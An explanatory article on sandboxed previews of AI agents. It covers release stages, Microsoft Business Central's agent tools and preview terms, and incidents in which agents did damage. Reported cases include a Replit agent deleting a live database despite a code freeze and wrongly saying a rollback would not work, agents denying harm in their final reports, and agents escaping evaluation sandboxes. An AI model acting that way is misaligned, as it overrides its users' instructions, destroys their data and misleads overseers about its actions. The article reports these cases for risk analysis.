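# Sandboxed previews of AI agents: why testing is kept apart from production and what early partner testing can show

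## What is a sandboxed preview of an AI agent?

A sandboxed preview is an early release of an AI agent that people can try only in a sandbox, an environment separate from the working system, where they can undo whatever the agent does. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that answers questions and also acts through software tools, such as by changing records or sending email. A preview is any release before the finished product that limits who may use it, where, or for what. Business software vendors and the laboratories that build the most capable AI models both release agents in this way, but many of their previews have no sandbox and rely instead on a small group of invited users, narrow permissions or a contract.

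### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an AI agent can take the next step itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists an agent's usual parts as a model that interprets the situation and chooses actions, external tools, outside data, a memory and some way of planning. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a function that looks up a customer or creates an invoice. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next request.

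To do any of this in a company's systems, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, that let a program act on a system. The accounting system typically checks the credential but not the reasoning behind the request, so a mistaken request with a valid key goes through. The six agencies give the hypothetical case of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

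*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes chatbots, which mostly cause harm when a person acts on their output, from agents, which can cause harm directly. To be included in its catalogue of 30 widely used agents, a system needed write access to a computer, some freedom to choose tools, and the ability to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Some products are both chatbot and agent. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, answers simple questions and operates websites from the same chat window, and its users may not foresee which requests will lead to real actions. Agents' tasks have also grown longer. The US standards agency NIST describes current agents as able to work for hours on their own, writing code, managing email and calendars, and shopping.

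### From development to production

One example is Microsoft's Payables Agent, which enters supplier invoices into a company's accounts, where mistakes cost money. It is part of Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and management software for smaller companies. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent watches a mailbox and imports each PDF that arrives. A text-recognition service extracts the details, and the agent looks for a matching supplier in the company's records. It then drafts the invoice line by line, with a note explaining which fields need review. An employee, whom Microsoft calls the agent supervisor, can correct the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. If the supplier is new, the supervisor can tell the agent to create a record, but the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Companies usually telephone a new supplier to confirm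 its bank details, and the block leaves time for the call.

A company building such an agent for itself would normally take it through four environments. In development, programmers write the agent's instructions and connect its tools, using a few invented invoices. In testing, they run it on a larger set whose correct entries they already know, including awkward cases such as a smudged scan, a duplicate, or an invoice in the wrong currency. Staging, the last step before release, matches the live system as closely as the company can manage, with the same software version and permissions, a recent copy of the supplier list and a realistic month-end rush, but it uses a dummy bank connection. Production is the live system, with the real mailbox and ledger and suppliers waiting to be paid. If the agent enters an invoice twice in testing, someone deletes the extra entry, but in production the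 company may pay the bill twice, and deleting the entry will not recover the money.

Real products do not always keep these four apart. Business Central customers can create production and sandbox environments, and an administrator can make a sandbox by copying the live environment, including its data. According to Microsoft's *Production and sandbox environments*, the copying process stops scheduled jobs, turns off any agents, removes certain passwords and email accounts, and blocks calls from add-on software to outside services until someone approves them. Without those precautions, a copied invoice agent could start working through the real mailbox alongside the original. The copy also runs on a different performance tier from the live system, so Microsoft recommends running speed tests in a separate production-type environment, which is effectively a staging environment.

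### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The sandbox in a sandboxed preview is a technical one, which Microsoft's *Sandbox Environments in Business Central* defines as a non-production environment, isolated from production, where people can explore and test without affecting the company's live data and settings. Engineers also use the word for an isolated environment in which a finished product runs, such as ChatGPT Agent's virtual computer, so an agent can run in a sandbox without being in preview. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of this kind of containment for 9 of their 30 agents, all of them already on the market.

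A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets a company try a new product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016, and the European Union's AI Act provides for others. These trials may involve real customers and real money. The shared name misleads people because an invoice agent could be in a regulatory sandbox and in production at the same time.

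### The stages of release

An environment is where software runs, while a release stage determines which outsiders can use it and what the vendor promises them. Vendors usually start with a private preview for a few chosen customers, followed by a public preview, which many call a beta, for a wider group. At general availability, the vendor offers the product to all customers with its normal support and terms. According to Microsoft's *What's new and planned for Dynamics 365 Business Central*, the Payables Agent entered public preview on 4 July 2025 and became generally available eighteen weeks later, on 7 November. Google says the preview stage for Google Cloud, its business computing service, lasts about six months on average.

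Vendors agree more on the order of release stages than on their names. When GitHub (2024), the code-hosting company, replaced "alpha" and "beta" with "preview", it explained that its private and public previews differ mainly in whether it announces them. A public preview may still have a waiting list. GitHub's *Exploring early access releases with feature preview* even states that public previews "can be public or private".

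The larger disagreement is over whether customers can use previews for live work. Google Cloud intends its previews for test environments only, unless it states otherwise. Esri, which makes mapping software, places "preview" after beta and invites customers to use its AI assistants in their own working environment (*Understanding AI assistants in preview*, 2025). Microsoft labelled the Payables Agent a "production-ready preview". A customer who applies one vendor's definition to another vendor's preview may therefore misuse it.

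What general availability means also varies by company. At Google Cloud, it means a product is ready for production use and, where one applies, covered by a service level agreement, a contractual promise about things such as how much of the time the service will be running. Esri completes its security and privacy checks by that point. Microsoft and Esri both reserve the right never to release a finished product, so a preview may never reach general availability.

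### Four ways to limit a preview

A vendor can restrict where the agent runs, who may use it, what it may do, or what the customer may use it for.

The first limit is on the environment where a feature can run. Microsoft says, for example, that the tool for designing agents in Business Central is available only in sandboxes. *Early Access and Limited Beta*, from the marketing software maker Uptempo, defines a "Limited Beta" as an unfinished feature that the company will switch on only in a customer's sandbox or test environment. If the sandbox really is separate from production, mistakes there damage only the copy.

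In Uptempo's other category, "Early Access", the company limits who takes part by enabling the feature only for particular customers who ask for it. These customers are early-adopter partners, meaning outside organisations or users who get access before general availability, usually in return for feedback. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also limited participation when it opened an agent that operates a web browser to 1,000 subscribers, as announced in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Limiting the number of participants limits the total harm, and the vendor can turn away anyone whose systems are too sensitive. It doesn't protect the individual tester, who would lose as much from a wrong payment as any later customer.

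Permission limits restrict what an agent can do wherever it runs. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses faults in customers' cloud systems, has two permission levels. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent at the "Reader" level can view systems but not change them, and a user must temporarily grant it wider access before it can act. An agent at the "Privileged" level has permission to make changes. Microsoft also offers a separate choice between a review mode, in which a person approves proposed actions, and an autonomous mode. The blocked supplier record in the Payables Agent is also a permission limit, built into one step of the work.

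The last kind of limit is contractual. Microsoft (2025) lets customers of its business software use "Early Access Previews" only for internal testing and feedback, never in production. Customers must keep what they learn confidential, and Microsoft caps its liability at 5,000 dollars. In its licence for pre-release software, GitHub warns that the software may delete or corrupt the user's data. Such terms determine who bears a loss but do not physically prevent it. In *Early Access*, Coder, which sells software for running programmers' workspaces, forbids production use of its agent product. But an administrator turns the product on with a server startup option that would presumably also work on a live server.

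A vendor can apply any of these limits without the others. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that Western Governors University, an online university with more than 191,000 students, ran its fault-finding agent in production before the preview launched, so a selected partner was testing it on live systems. AWS (2026) did not announce general availability until March. The Business Central design tool is nearly the opposite. It never runs in production, but customers can use it without an invitation if they have a sandbox on a recent version of the software, the right permissions and a billing arrangement.

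Other previews combine the limits differently. Microsoft's public preview of the Azure SRE Agent was open to everyone without sign-up (Jain, 2025). The agent worked on customers' actual cloud resources, so protection depended largely on the permissions each customer chose. Anthropic's browser agent went to a small group, worked on real websites and asked for confirmation before risky steps such as purchases. Coder opens its product to its whole user community but bans production use. A finance director who hears that an invoice agent is "in preview" still has to find out whether it writes to the real ledger, who else has it, whether a person approves each entry, and what the contract allows.

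### What a preview is meant to find out

Vendors and customers need a preview to show whether the agent is safe enough and whether it does the job. For the invoice agent, safety depends partly on how often a wrong amount goes unnoticed and whether a forged email could put a fraudster on the supplier list. Its usefulness depends on how many invoices go through without correction and whether it saves more hours than people spend checking it.

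An agent can do well on one question and badly on the other. One that passes every invoice to a person is very safe but saves nobody any time. Another might enter a thousand invoices correctly and still fail at the first prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it serve the attacker. Evidence about usefulness also builds up faster than evidence about safety. Ordinary invoices arrive every day, so a few weeks of use will show a good deal about usefulness, but forged invoices are rare and may not appear in that time.

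Previews serve different purposes. Anthropic gave safety as a main reason for its browser pilot, since its internal tests could not reproduce the range of websites, requests and attacks that people encounter in real browsing. Coder mostly seeks feedback on workflows, missing features and performance. Esri's customers start using its assistants, and learning whether they are useful, before Esri has finished validating their security and privacy.

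How safe an agent needs to be depends on what it will be allowed to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance recommends testing agents in a sandbox before production, widening their access in phases, and confining them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An invoice agent that gets one entry in fifty wrong might be tolerable while a person checks every draft, but that error rate would be far too high if the agent sent the payments itself.

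## How does a sandbox-only preview run in practice?

Microsoft's sandbox-only tool for designing agents in Business Central, its accounting system, lets a consultant or accountant create an agent without writing code. They describe the agent in plain English, then watch it work through the system's screens. Programmers can use a separate coding kit, the Agent SDK for AL, named after Business Central's programming language. Companies may use agents built with the coding kit in production, but not agents made with the design tool.

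### From private preview to a missed release date

Microsoft announced the design tool, then called Agent Builder Playground, at BCTechDays 2025, a conference for Business Central developers. The Business Central blogger ajkauffmann (2026) writes in *Designing Agents for Business Central* that only selected partners could use it at that point. Microsoft demonstrated it again in November at Directions EMEA, a partner conference in Poznań. Gumpert (2025) reports in *Directions EMEA 2025* that Microsoft was planning agent-building tools for business consultants as well as programmers. The public preview began on 6 February 2026 and opened the tool to Business Central's online customers, still only in sandboxes.

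Microsoft's tool for designing agents in Business Central is probably still in preview. The company planned to make it generally available in May 2026 (*Envision and design AI agents in Business Central*). Late that month, Microsoft still listed only a month for the tool, which suggests it had not been released, since released features get a full date. Lubenheimer's *Build Your Own Agent with the Custom Agent Designer* (2026), a practitioner's guide last revised in early September, gives October as the new target. Version 29 of Business Central came out on 1 October (Karolak, *Docs*, 2026), but Microsoft's *What's New or Changed in Business Central 2026 release wave 2* (2026) does not include the tool among the new agent features. Microsoft also left it out of the changes listed for the next update, on 6 November. The company's public roadmap cannot be used to confirm the tool's status, because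 Microsoft removes features from it whether they are released, cancelled or postponed.

The coding kit moved to production faster. Microsoft let programmers evaluate it in sandboxes from version 27.4 and has supported it in production since version 28.1, although it is still a preview.

For a while Microsoft's documentation mixed up the design tool and the coding kit. In May 2026 a notice at the top of the design tool's overview page described the feature as "supported in production environments", but the list of limitations further down the page included "never in production". By June Microsoft had reworded the notice on related pages to specify that the design tool was for sandboxes only and that the coding kit was also for production.

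The product's label adds to the confusion. Administrators switch on the design tool under the heading "Production ready previews", according to Microsoft's *Create and activate an agent (preview)*. Tigunia's *The Complete Guide to Business Central AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's guide from late May, counts the tool among three "production-ready" agents. In Microsoft's preview terms, however, the phrase is a legal label for previews that have most of the privacy and security measures of a finished product, and which customers may therefore use to process personal data. It does not mean that a tool can run in a live system.

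### From written instructions to a working agent

Microsoft divides an agent's lifecycle in the design tool into six stages: create, configure, activate, iterate, graduate and clean up. Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to check sales orders before the warehouse ships them. Microsoft supplies a template called Sales Validation for roughly this job.

An administrator first turns on the feature and sets up billing, because every step the agent takes uses paid credits. The wholesaler's consultant then creates the agent, gives it a name and a profile (Business Central's term for the set of screens and buttons that go with a job), chooses its permissions and writes its instructions. The instructions are ordinary sentences, but certain phrases trigger particular behaviour. "Request a review", for example, makes the agent pause for a person's confirmation, and "memorize" makes it store a value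 for later. Lubenheimer warns that without "memorize", an agent can lose what it has just read on a page.

After activating the agent, the consultant types in a task, such as a request to check the orders due to ship on Friday, and the agent starts opening pages. A log records what it read, what it did and how it reasoned. If the agent approves an order for goods that are out of stock, the consultant looks for the step where it went wrong, rewrites the instruction and runs the task again. Lubenheimer recommends working out how the agent could misread each rule and then testing for that. A rule about unknown customers, for instance, should tell the agent to ask for help and not to create a new customer record.

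To "graduate" an agent means to build it again, not to promote the prototype to the live system. In the procedure ajkauffmann describes, the consultant exports the design as a file, and a programmer starts a new project with the coding kit, copies in the configuration and writes the code that will start the agent. Business Central cannot turn the file into a finished agent by itself, but an AI coding assistant can do much of the conversion, which may take 15 minutes or more. The last stage, cleaning up, involves switching off the prototype and deleting it.

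Many early users, including ajkauffmann by his own admission, built an agent, got it working and then looked for a way to put it into production. They also wanted to know how posting a document could start the agent automatically, which the design tool does not allow. ajkauffmann mostly blames the users for not reading Microsoft's message closely, but the mistake was easy to make with a tool that was aimed at consultants and had a "create new agent" button.

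Lubenheimer argues that lessons from the sandbox carry over because the prototype and the finished agent share the same runtime, the software that carries out an agent's steps. The instructions should therefore work much as before. But the rebuilt agent also has new code that controls when it starts and what it receives, and nobody has tested that code in the design tool. The wholesaler needs to test the finished agent in a sandbox too, which Microsoft strongly recommends before any move to production.

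### What the agent may see and do

Business Central treats an agent as another user. Its permission sets determine which data and actions it can use, and its profile determines which parts of the screen it can see and work with. The sales-order agent might have permission to read customer records and change orders, with a profile that hides everything related to payroll. Lubenheimer considers trimming the profile the most valuable step in the process, because an agent that sees fewer buttons makes fewer mistakes and costs less to run.

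An agent also cannot have more permissions than the person who created it, so a junior employee cannot build one to reach records that are off limits to them. This limit does much less when the creator is a system administrator, whose own permissions are very broad. The agent's access then stays narrow only if the administrator takes care to restrict it. Microsoft advises granting only the permissions the task requires.

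These rules affect what a test result means. If an administrator tests the order-checking agent with wide access and the company later runs it with narrow access, the agent may fail on a page it can no longer open. Testing with narrow access and then running the agent with wider access is more dangerous. An agent that never deleted a record in the sandbox may have lacked permission to delete one, so the test gives no assurance about a live version with broader rights.

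Some failures come from the preview's own restrictions. An agent can work with only one list on any page, so on a sales order with both product lines and a list of notes, it may be unable to reach the notes. It also cannot use Business Central's search to find a page. A wholesaler whose agent keeps missing delivery notes should check for such a restriction before blaming the instructions or the model.

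### What the trial runs can show

A trial is more informative when the agent runs on a copy of the company's real data, because real records contain misspelt names, duplicate customers and forgotten discounts that people writing test data wouldn't think to include. The wholesaler could also run the agent on last month's orders and compare its decisions with those of the staff, as long as the copy was made before the staff dealt with those orders. Even with copied data, a sandbox can still differ from production, for example in its database configuration. Microsoft began previewing a way to match that configuration to the live one only in November 2026.

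Customer data copied into the sandbox is still confidential. The wholesaler can restore a copied address if the agent changes it, but can't undo the disclosure if someone without the right to see the address reads it. Testers with a special diagnostic permission can view the contents of the pages the agent worked on. A company therefore has to control access to the sandbox almost as carefully as access to the live system.

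Email is less realistic than the data because the design tool has no mailbox connection. Microsoft suggests simulating an incoming message by pasting its header and body into a task, which tests whether the agent can understand a message that a person has already chosen. Suppose the wholesaler receives 200 emails a day, of which 60 are orders. A tester who pastes in the 60 orders learns how well the agent reads orders but not how it would treat the other 140 messages, which might include complaints, advertisements, and duplicates of orders it has already handled.

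Pasting also leaves out most of the security problem. The tester can write an email with hidden instructions and see whether the agent obeys, which can reveal a weakness. But this covers only attacks the tester thought of, and it bypasses any checks a live system might make on who sent the message. A fuller test has to wait until programmers build the agent with the coding kit and connect a real email trigger.

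Microsoft tells customers not to use the design tool when "compliance or security evaluation is the primary goal". This is sensible advice because the agent under test will never go live, its triggers are missing, and Microsoft may change the tool's behaviour at any time. A month of clean runs would be reasonable evidence that an agent can follow the wholesaler's rules for checking orders and that the finished version is worth paying for, but poor evidence that the finished version could withstand an attack or satisfy an auditor.

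### What preview terms promise

A vendor's preview terms mostly state what it does not promise. Microsoft provides previews of its business software "as-is", "with all faults" and "as available", without the service levels or warranty that come with finished products. Google Cloud also supplies its pre-release services "as is". Smaller vendors use similar language, as in Witivio's *AI desk Pro Preview Features*, the terms for a product that companies use to build support agents.

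Preview users get little or no support. According to Microsoft's *What are preview features*, written for its sales software, the company's support staff do not cover production use of previews but may try to help in some cases. Witivio asks customers not to open support tickets about previews. They can report problems through a form but should not expect an individual reply.

Vendors also reserve the right to change or withdraw a preview without notice. Microsoft provides sandboxes in which customers can try the next version of Business Central. *The public preview for Dynamics 365 Business Central 2026 release wave 2* (yzhums, 2026) reproduces a warning to administrators that Microsoft may delete such a sandbox without notice and that it can never become a production system. Because a preview can change, the order-checking agent that passed in March may be running on different software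 by June, so a company should note the version with every result and repeat its important tests after each change.

If something goes wrong, the customer bears most of the loss. Microsoft caps its liability for early access previews at a fixed sum, and Witivio limits its own to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Microsoft also excludes early access previews from its Customer Copyright Commitment, its promise to customers about copyright claims over AI output.

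Rules on production use vary with the kind of preview. Microsoft does not intend generative AI previews in its business software for live use unless its documentation explicitly says otherwise, so the contradictory notice about the design tool mattered. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers agree not to use such products "for commercial or production purposes" or show the output to third parties, unless Google permits it in writing. Witivio has a looser rule that preview features "must not be used for critical business processes", which leaves each customer to decide which of its processes are critical.

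Security and privacy commitments may be weaker too. Microsoft (2026) warns in the terms for Azure, its cloud computing service, that some preview models may behave unexpectedly and be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules). It also tells customers of its business software to keep personal data out of previews unless the preview specifically allows it.

As a result, two sandbox-only previews in the same product can have opposite rules about data. The design tool accepts copies of customer records. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot* (2026) describes a newer preview that lets the company's AI assistant create, edit and delete records and post orders, saving each change immediately. Only partners with a special licence can try it, in early access sandboxes, and Microsoft's terms do not allow personal data in early access previews. Microsoft suggests practising on the records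 of Cronus, a fictional company. Partners can learn whether the assistant follows instructions this way, but they will learn less about how it handles years of untidy records.

These documents contain few firm promises. Microsoft commits to applying most of its usual privacy and security measures to production-ready previews, and Witivio promises to announce any price before charging it.

### Early feedback or early advertising?

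Some observers think vendors now announce previews mainly for publicity. Constellation Research's *The private preview plague* (2026) argues that vendors feel they must keep announcing something involving agents, and that they time previews to draw attention away from rivals' conferences. It cites the payments company Stripe, which announced 288 new products and improvements at its 2026 conference in a post that used the phrase "private preview" 84 times. The article advises buyers to disregard anything without an availability date in the next eight weeks.

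The complaint is commentary, and the Stripe figure counts mentions of a phrase, so it could count the same product more than once. But the design tool's history gives the complaint some support. Microsoft presented the tool at two conferences before most customers could try it, then missed its target for general availability. A buyer who followed the eight-week rule in February 2026 would have ignored the tool and lost nothing in production, where it still cannot run. The rule would also have led that buyer to dismiss the Payables Agent when its public preview began, although the agent reached general availability eighteen weeks later. The rule helps someone who needs a working product soon, but it is less useful to a company that wants to influence a product or prepare for it.

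Vendors reply that they cannot finish these products without outside users. In its terms for one Azure communications service, Microsoft calls customer feedback "essential to the successful development of preview services". Microsoft has a legal reason to word this strongly, because it uses the sentence to justify processing feedback under European privacy law. Witivio's feedback form is better evidence that a vendor takes feedback seriously. On it, customers describe what they were doing, what they expected, what happened instead, and how the change affected users. An engineer can use those details to find a fault, which is usually impossible with only a general satisfaction score.

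Early users of the design tool gave this kind of practical feedback. ajkauffmann reports that people asked why it took five clicks to create a task, and wanted Microsoft to make the page for editing instructions available in finished agents too. Customers can also benefit before a product is finished. Lubenheimer says the slowest part of an agent project used to be the back-and-forth between the business and its programmers about what the agent should do, and that a prototype lets them settle those questions in a morning. This is one practitioner's experience, but the benefit doesn't depend on the design tool ever reaching production.

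A preview can also be a commercial product. Microsoft sold its Sales Order Agent, which reads customers' emails and drafts quotes and orders, as a "paid public preview". By default, a person had to approve each message before it went out. Microsoft's *Update 26.0 for Business Central 2025 release wave 1* (2025) made the agent available in more countries, including Britain and Canada, as a "production-ready preview". Customers were therefore paying for an agent that dealt with real buyers while Microsoft still classed it as unfinished. Price is a poor guide to how mature a preview is, since Microsoft charges for each step of a prototype in the design tool but lets partners try Edit with Copilot for free.

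## Why keep an agent out of production, and what happens when it gets there too soon?

Companies keep an untested agent out of production because its mistakes there can destroy data, send money to the wrong people or expose confidential records. A live system is also a poor place to run a fair test. The rule of testing in a separate environment predates AI agents, and at least one of the best-known agent accidents happened where that separation was missing.

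### The reasons for separation

Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, such as paying an invoice twice or sending out a confidential email. Whether a company can recover deleted data depends on its backups. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) counted 72 incidents from public reports about agents that did real damage outside research demonstrations and vendors' own tests. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents.

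An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone steps in. In one incident from the same collection, a user told an email assistant only to suggest messages to delete. The software lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. A company can require a person to approve each deletion, but then the agent can delete messages only as fast as that person can review them.

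Agents often work with the same permissions as the person who started them. A senior engineer may have permission to delete an entire cloud environment and use it once a year, after talking to a colleague. An agent running under that engineer's account has the same permission during every routine job, but it has no colleague to consult before using it.

An AI agent can respond to the same request with different actions, because a language model usually chooses its output partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the job. One passed test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for most ordinary software, which does the same thing each time it gets the same input. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an agent had wiped a live database, current models wiped it again in about half of the runs. An agent that fails half the time still has a one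 in eight chance of passing three tests in a row.

Even an agent that changes nothing can leak what it reads. Customer details may end up in a log, a web search or a message to the wrong person. In one catalogued case, coding agents used employees' accounts to publish internal screenshots in public code repositories.

Testers also need to reset the system and run the same job again. To compare two versions of the invoice agent, they have to give both the same unpaid invoices and the same supplier list. On the live ledger, the first version's entries would change the job before the second version started.

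Wang and colleagues relied on resets for their main experiment, which nobody could responsibly run on a company's real accounts. For nearly every incident, they built at least two versions of a small simulated system that differed in the suspected cause, such as whether the software tests used the live database or a temporary one. They ran five current models in each version, and a program checked the final state for damage. Across 108 of these rebuilds, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of runs without it.

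### An older rule from information security

NIST includes the rule as control CM-4(1) in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. Under Revision 4, from 2013, organisations were to analyse changes in a separate test environment before making them in the live one, looking for security problems caused by "flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice", as quoted in Cloudaware's *CM-4 (1) SEPARATE TEST ENVIRONMENTS*. Under Revision 5, the current version, they also look for privacy problems.

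NIST accepts physical separation or logical separation, such as separate accounts and networks on shared machines. Test activity must not affect the live system, and live information must not accidentally enter the test environment. Cloudaware's *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments (H)* lists the control in the High set of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, so it isn't compulsory everywhere. The High set is for systems where a security failure could do severe damage.

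The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 applies the rule more widely. Control 8.31 in the 2022 edition requires an organisation to separate and secure its development, testing and production environments. It replaced two controls from the 2013 edition, one on separating the environments and one on securing development. Control 8.33 covers choosing and protecting test data. A company seeking certification can leave out a control only if it justifies the decision in writing.

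Both standards suit a team that prepares a change, tests it and then puts it into the live system. An agent makes new changes whenever it runs a command, so testing the agent beforehand doesn't test everything it will later do. A rule requiring separation also doesn't guarantee that the separation will hold, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when agents got out of its evaluation sandboxes.

### What two errors a month would cost

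Suppose a wholesaler's agent handles 10,000 orders a month. If it makes a destructive error, such as deleting a batch of orders, once in every 5,000 orders it handles, it will make two such errors a month on average.

The same two errors have different consequences in a sandbox and in production, which can be illustrated with invented prices. In a sandbox, a technician restores the saved copy after each error. If that takes an hour and costs $50, the two errors cost $100. In production, the wholesaler has to recover the data, re-enter what the backup missed and compensate customers whose goods arrive late. If each error costs $20,000, the monthly bill is $40,000.

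Two errors a month is an average, so individual months will vary. If errors occur independently, the chance of a month with none is (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 13.5%. About one wholesaler in seven would have no errors in its first month in production and might conclude that the agent was safe. Almost a third would have three or more.

Keeping the agent in the sandbox also costs money, because it checks no real orders there. Suppose each order it handles in production saves $3 of staff time, so that a month in the sandbox gives up $30,000 in savings. Going live would save that $30,000 but lose $40,000 to errors, so the wholesaler does better to wait. If each error cost only $5,000, going live would save $20,000 a month after losses, which the wholesaler would give up by waiting. The two options break even at about $15,000 per error.

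Waiting also helps only if the wholesaler uses the time to fix something. Errors that nobody notices in the sandbox will happen again in production. But if the team finds the fault and cuts the rate to one error in 50,000 tasks, the expected loss falls to $4,000 a month and the agent becomes worth $26,000 a month.

An average loss can also hide a ruinous one. An average of $20,000 per error could come from a hundred errors that each cost $20,000, or from 99 that cost almost nothing and one that costs $2 million. A small company might not survive the second case, even though the calculation gives the same result for both.

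### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with the AI agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

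The warnings did not protect the data, but a technical barrier would have. Replit used one database for both the preview and the published app, so an agent doing development work had direct access to live data. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that the two shared a database. Fortune reported that month that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had confirmed that an agent in development deleted production data and had written that this "should never be possible". Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, would not work.

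It is less certain why the agent deleted the database. SaaStr and Fortune both repeat the explanation it generated afterwards, that it panicked when database queries came back empty, but agents' accounts of their own mistakes are poor evidence. In 77 of the 136 harmful runs that Wang and colleagues recorded with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message left out or denied the harm.

Their rebuild of the incident tests the effect of the shared database. A user asks the agent to repair a search feature during a code freeze. The project's automated tests recreate a table of executives each time they run, and in one version of the rebuild they do this in the live database. In that version, an agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as most programmers would, wipes 1,206 records. The models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and none of the 15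 with a temporary one.

That is good evidence that a shared database can make a routine step disastrous, but it doesn't establish what Replit's agent ran. SaaStr mentions destructive commands but not a test suite. The product built around the model also matters. When the researchers gave the same job to two finished coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither wiped anything in three runs.

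Within days Replit announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Its agent can now edit the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. Publishing a new version still carries some risk, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the user has renamed a column and doesn't confirm the new name, the data in it is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of production and waits for the user's approval.

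Some older apps kept sharing databases long after the announcement. Under Replit's previous system, a user who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps wrote to the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

### Thirteen hours at AWS

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper had four sources for this and put the interruption at 13 hours.

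Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the event extremely limited and reported no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had wider permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which is compatible with Kiro having carried out the deletion. The Financial Times also described a problem with access. Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and nobody had to give the second approval that such a change would normally need. The misconfigured access made the deletion possible and, according to the newspaper, the agent chose to do it. It is still disputed whether an engineer with the same access would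 have made the same choice.

After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error, but a second reviewer can catch a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposes it, so the requirement is consistent with either explanation. An attempt by Wang and colleagues to recreate the incident as a cloud operations job doesn't settle the cause either. None of their models took the destructive step, but public reports give the command and very little about what led to it, so the researchers had to guess the circumstances.

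Accounts also differ on how often this has happened. Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another of the company's agents, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes internal documents that originally listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a later series of failures on Amazon's website and app. Someone removed the reference before the meeting about those failures. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

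### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 news sites reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality series, weeks before its premiere. The story came from anonymous sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing of an AI agent. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* spread the claim in English the same day.

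The claim was probably false. TV4 investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027. The finding is the broadcaster's own, while the evidence for the claim is anonymous. Wang and colleagues checked 253 stories and list this as one of two that the best available source contradicted.

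### Why incident databases give no failure rate

Incident databases show that agent accidents go well beyond a few famous cases. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. In 92 of them a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. The security company Cyera reviewed more than 7,200 public reports for *Agent-Inflicted Damage* and counted 344 verified cases of damage to organisations, 188 of them with no outside attacker. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 695 incidents between agents and the people using or encountering them. The totals differ because each team defines "agent" and "incident" differently.

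The databases are most useful for finding out how agents fail. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 real-world incidents. In most of those 62, the agent was doing its assigned job and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a file path that led to production or an amount in the wrong unit. Testing an agent only against hostile emails would miss these failures.

Nobody can turn these totals into a failure rate, because no database records how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Suppose a database lists five deletions by each of two agents, one of which handled 10,000 tasks and the other 10 million. Their entries would look alike, even though the first agent failed once in 2,000 tasks and the second once in two million.

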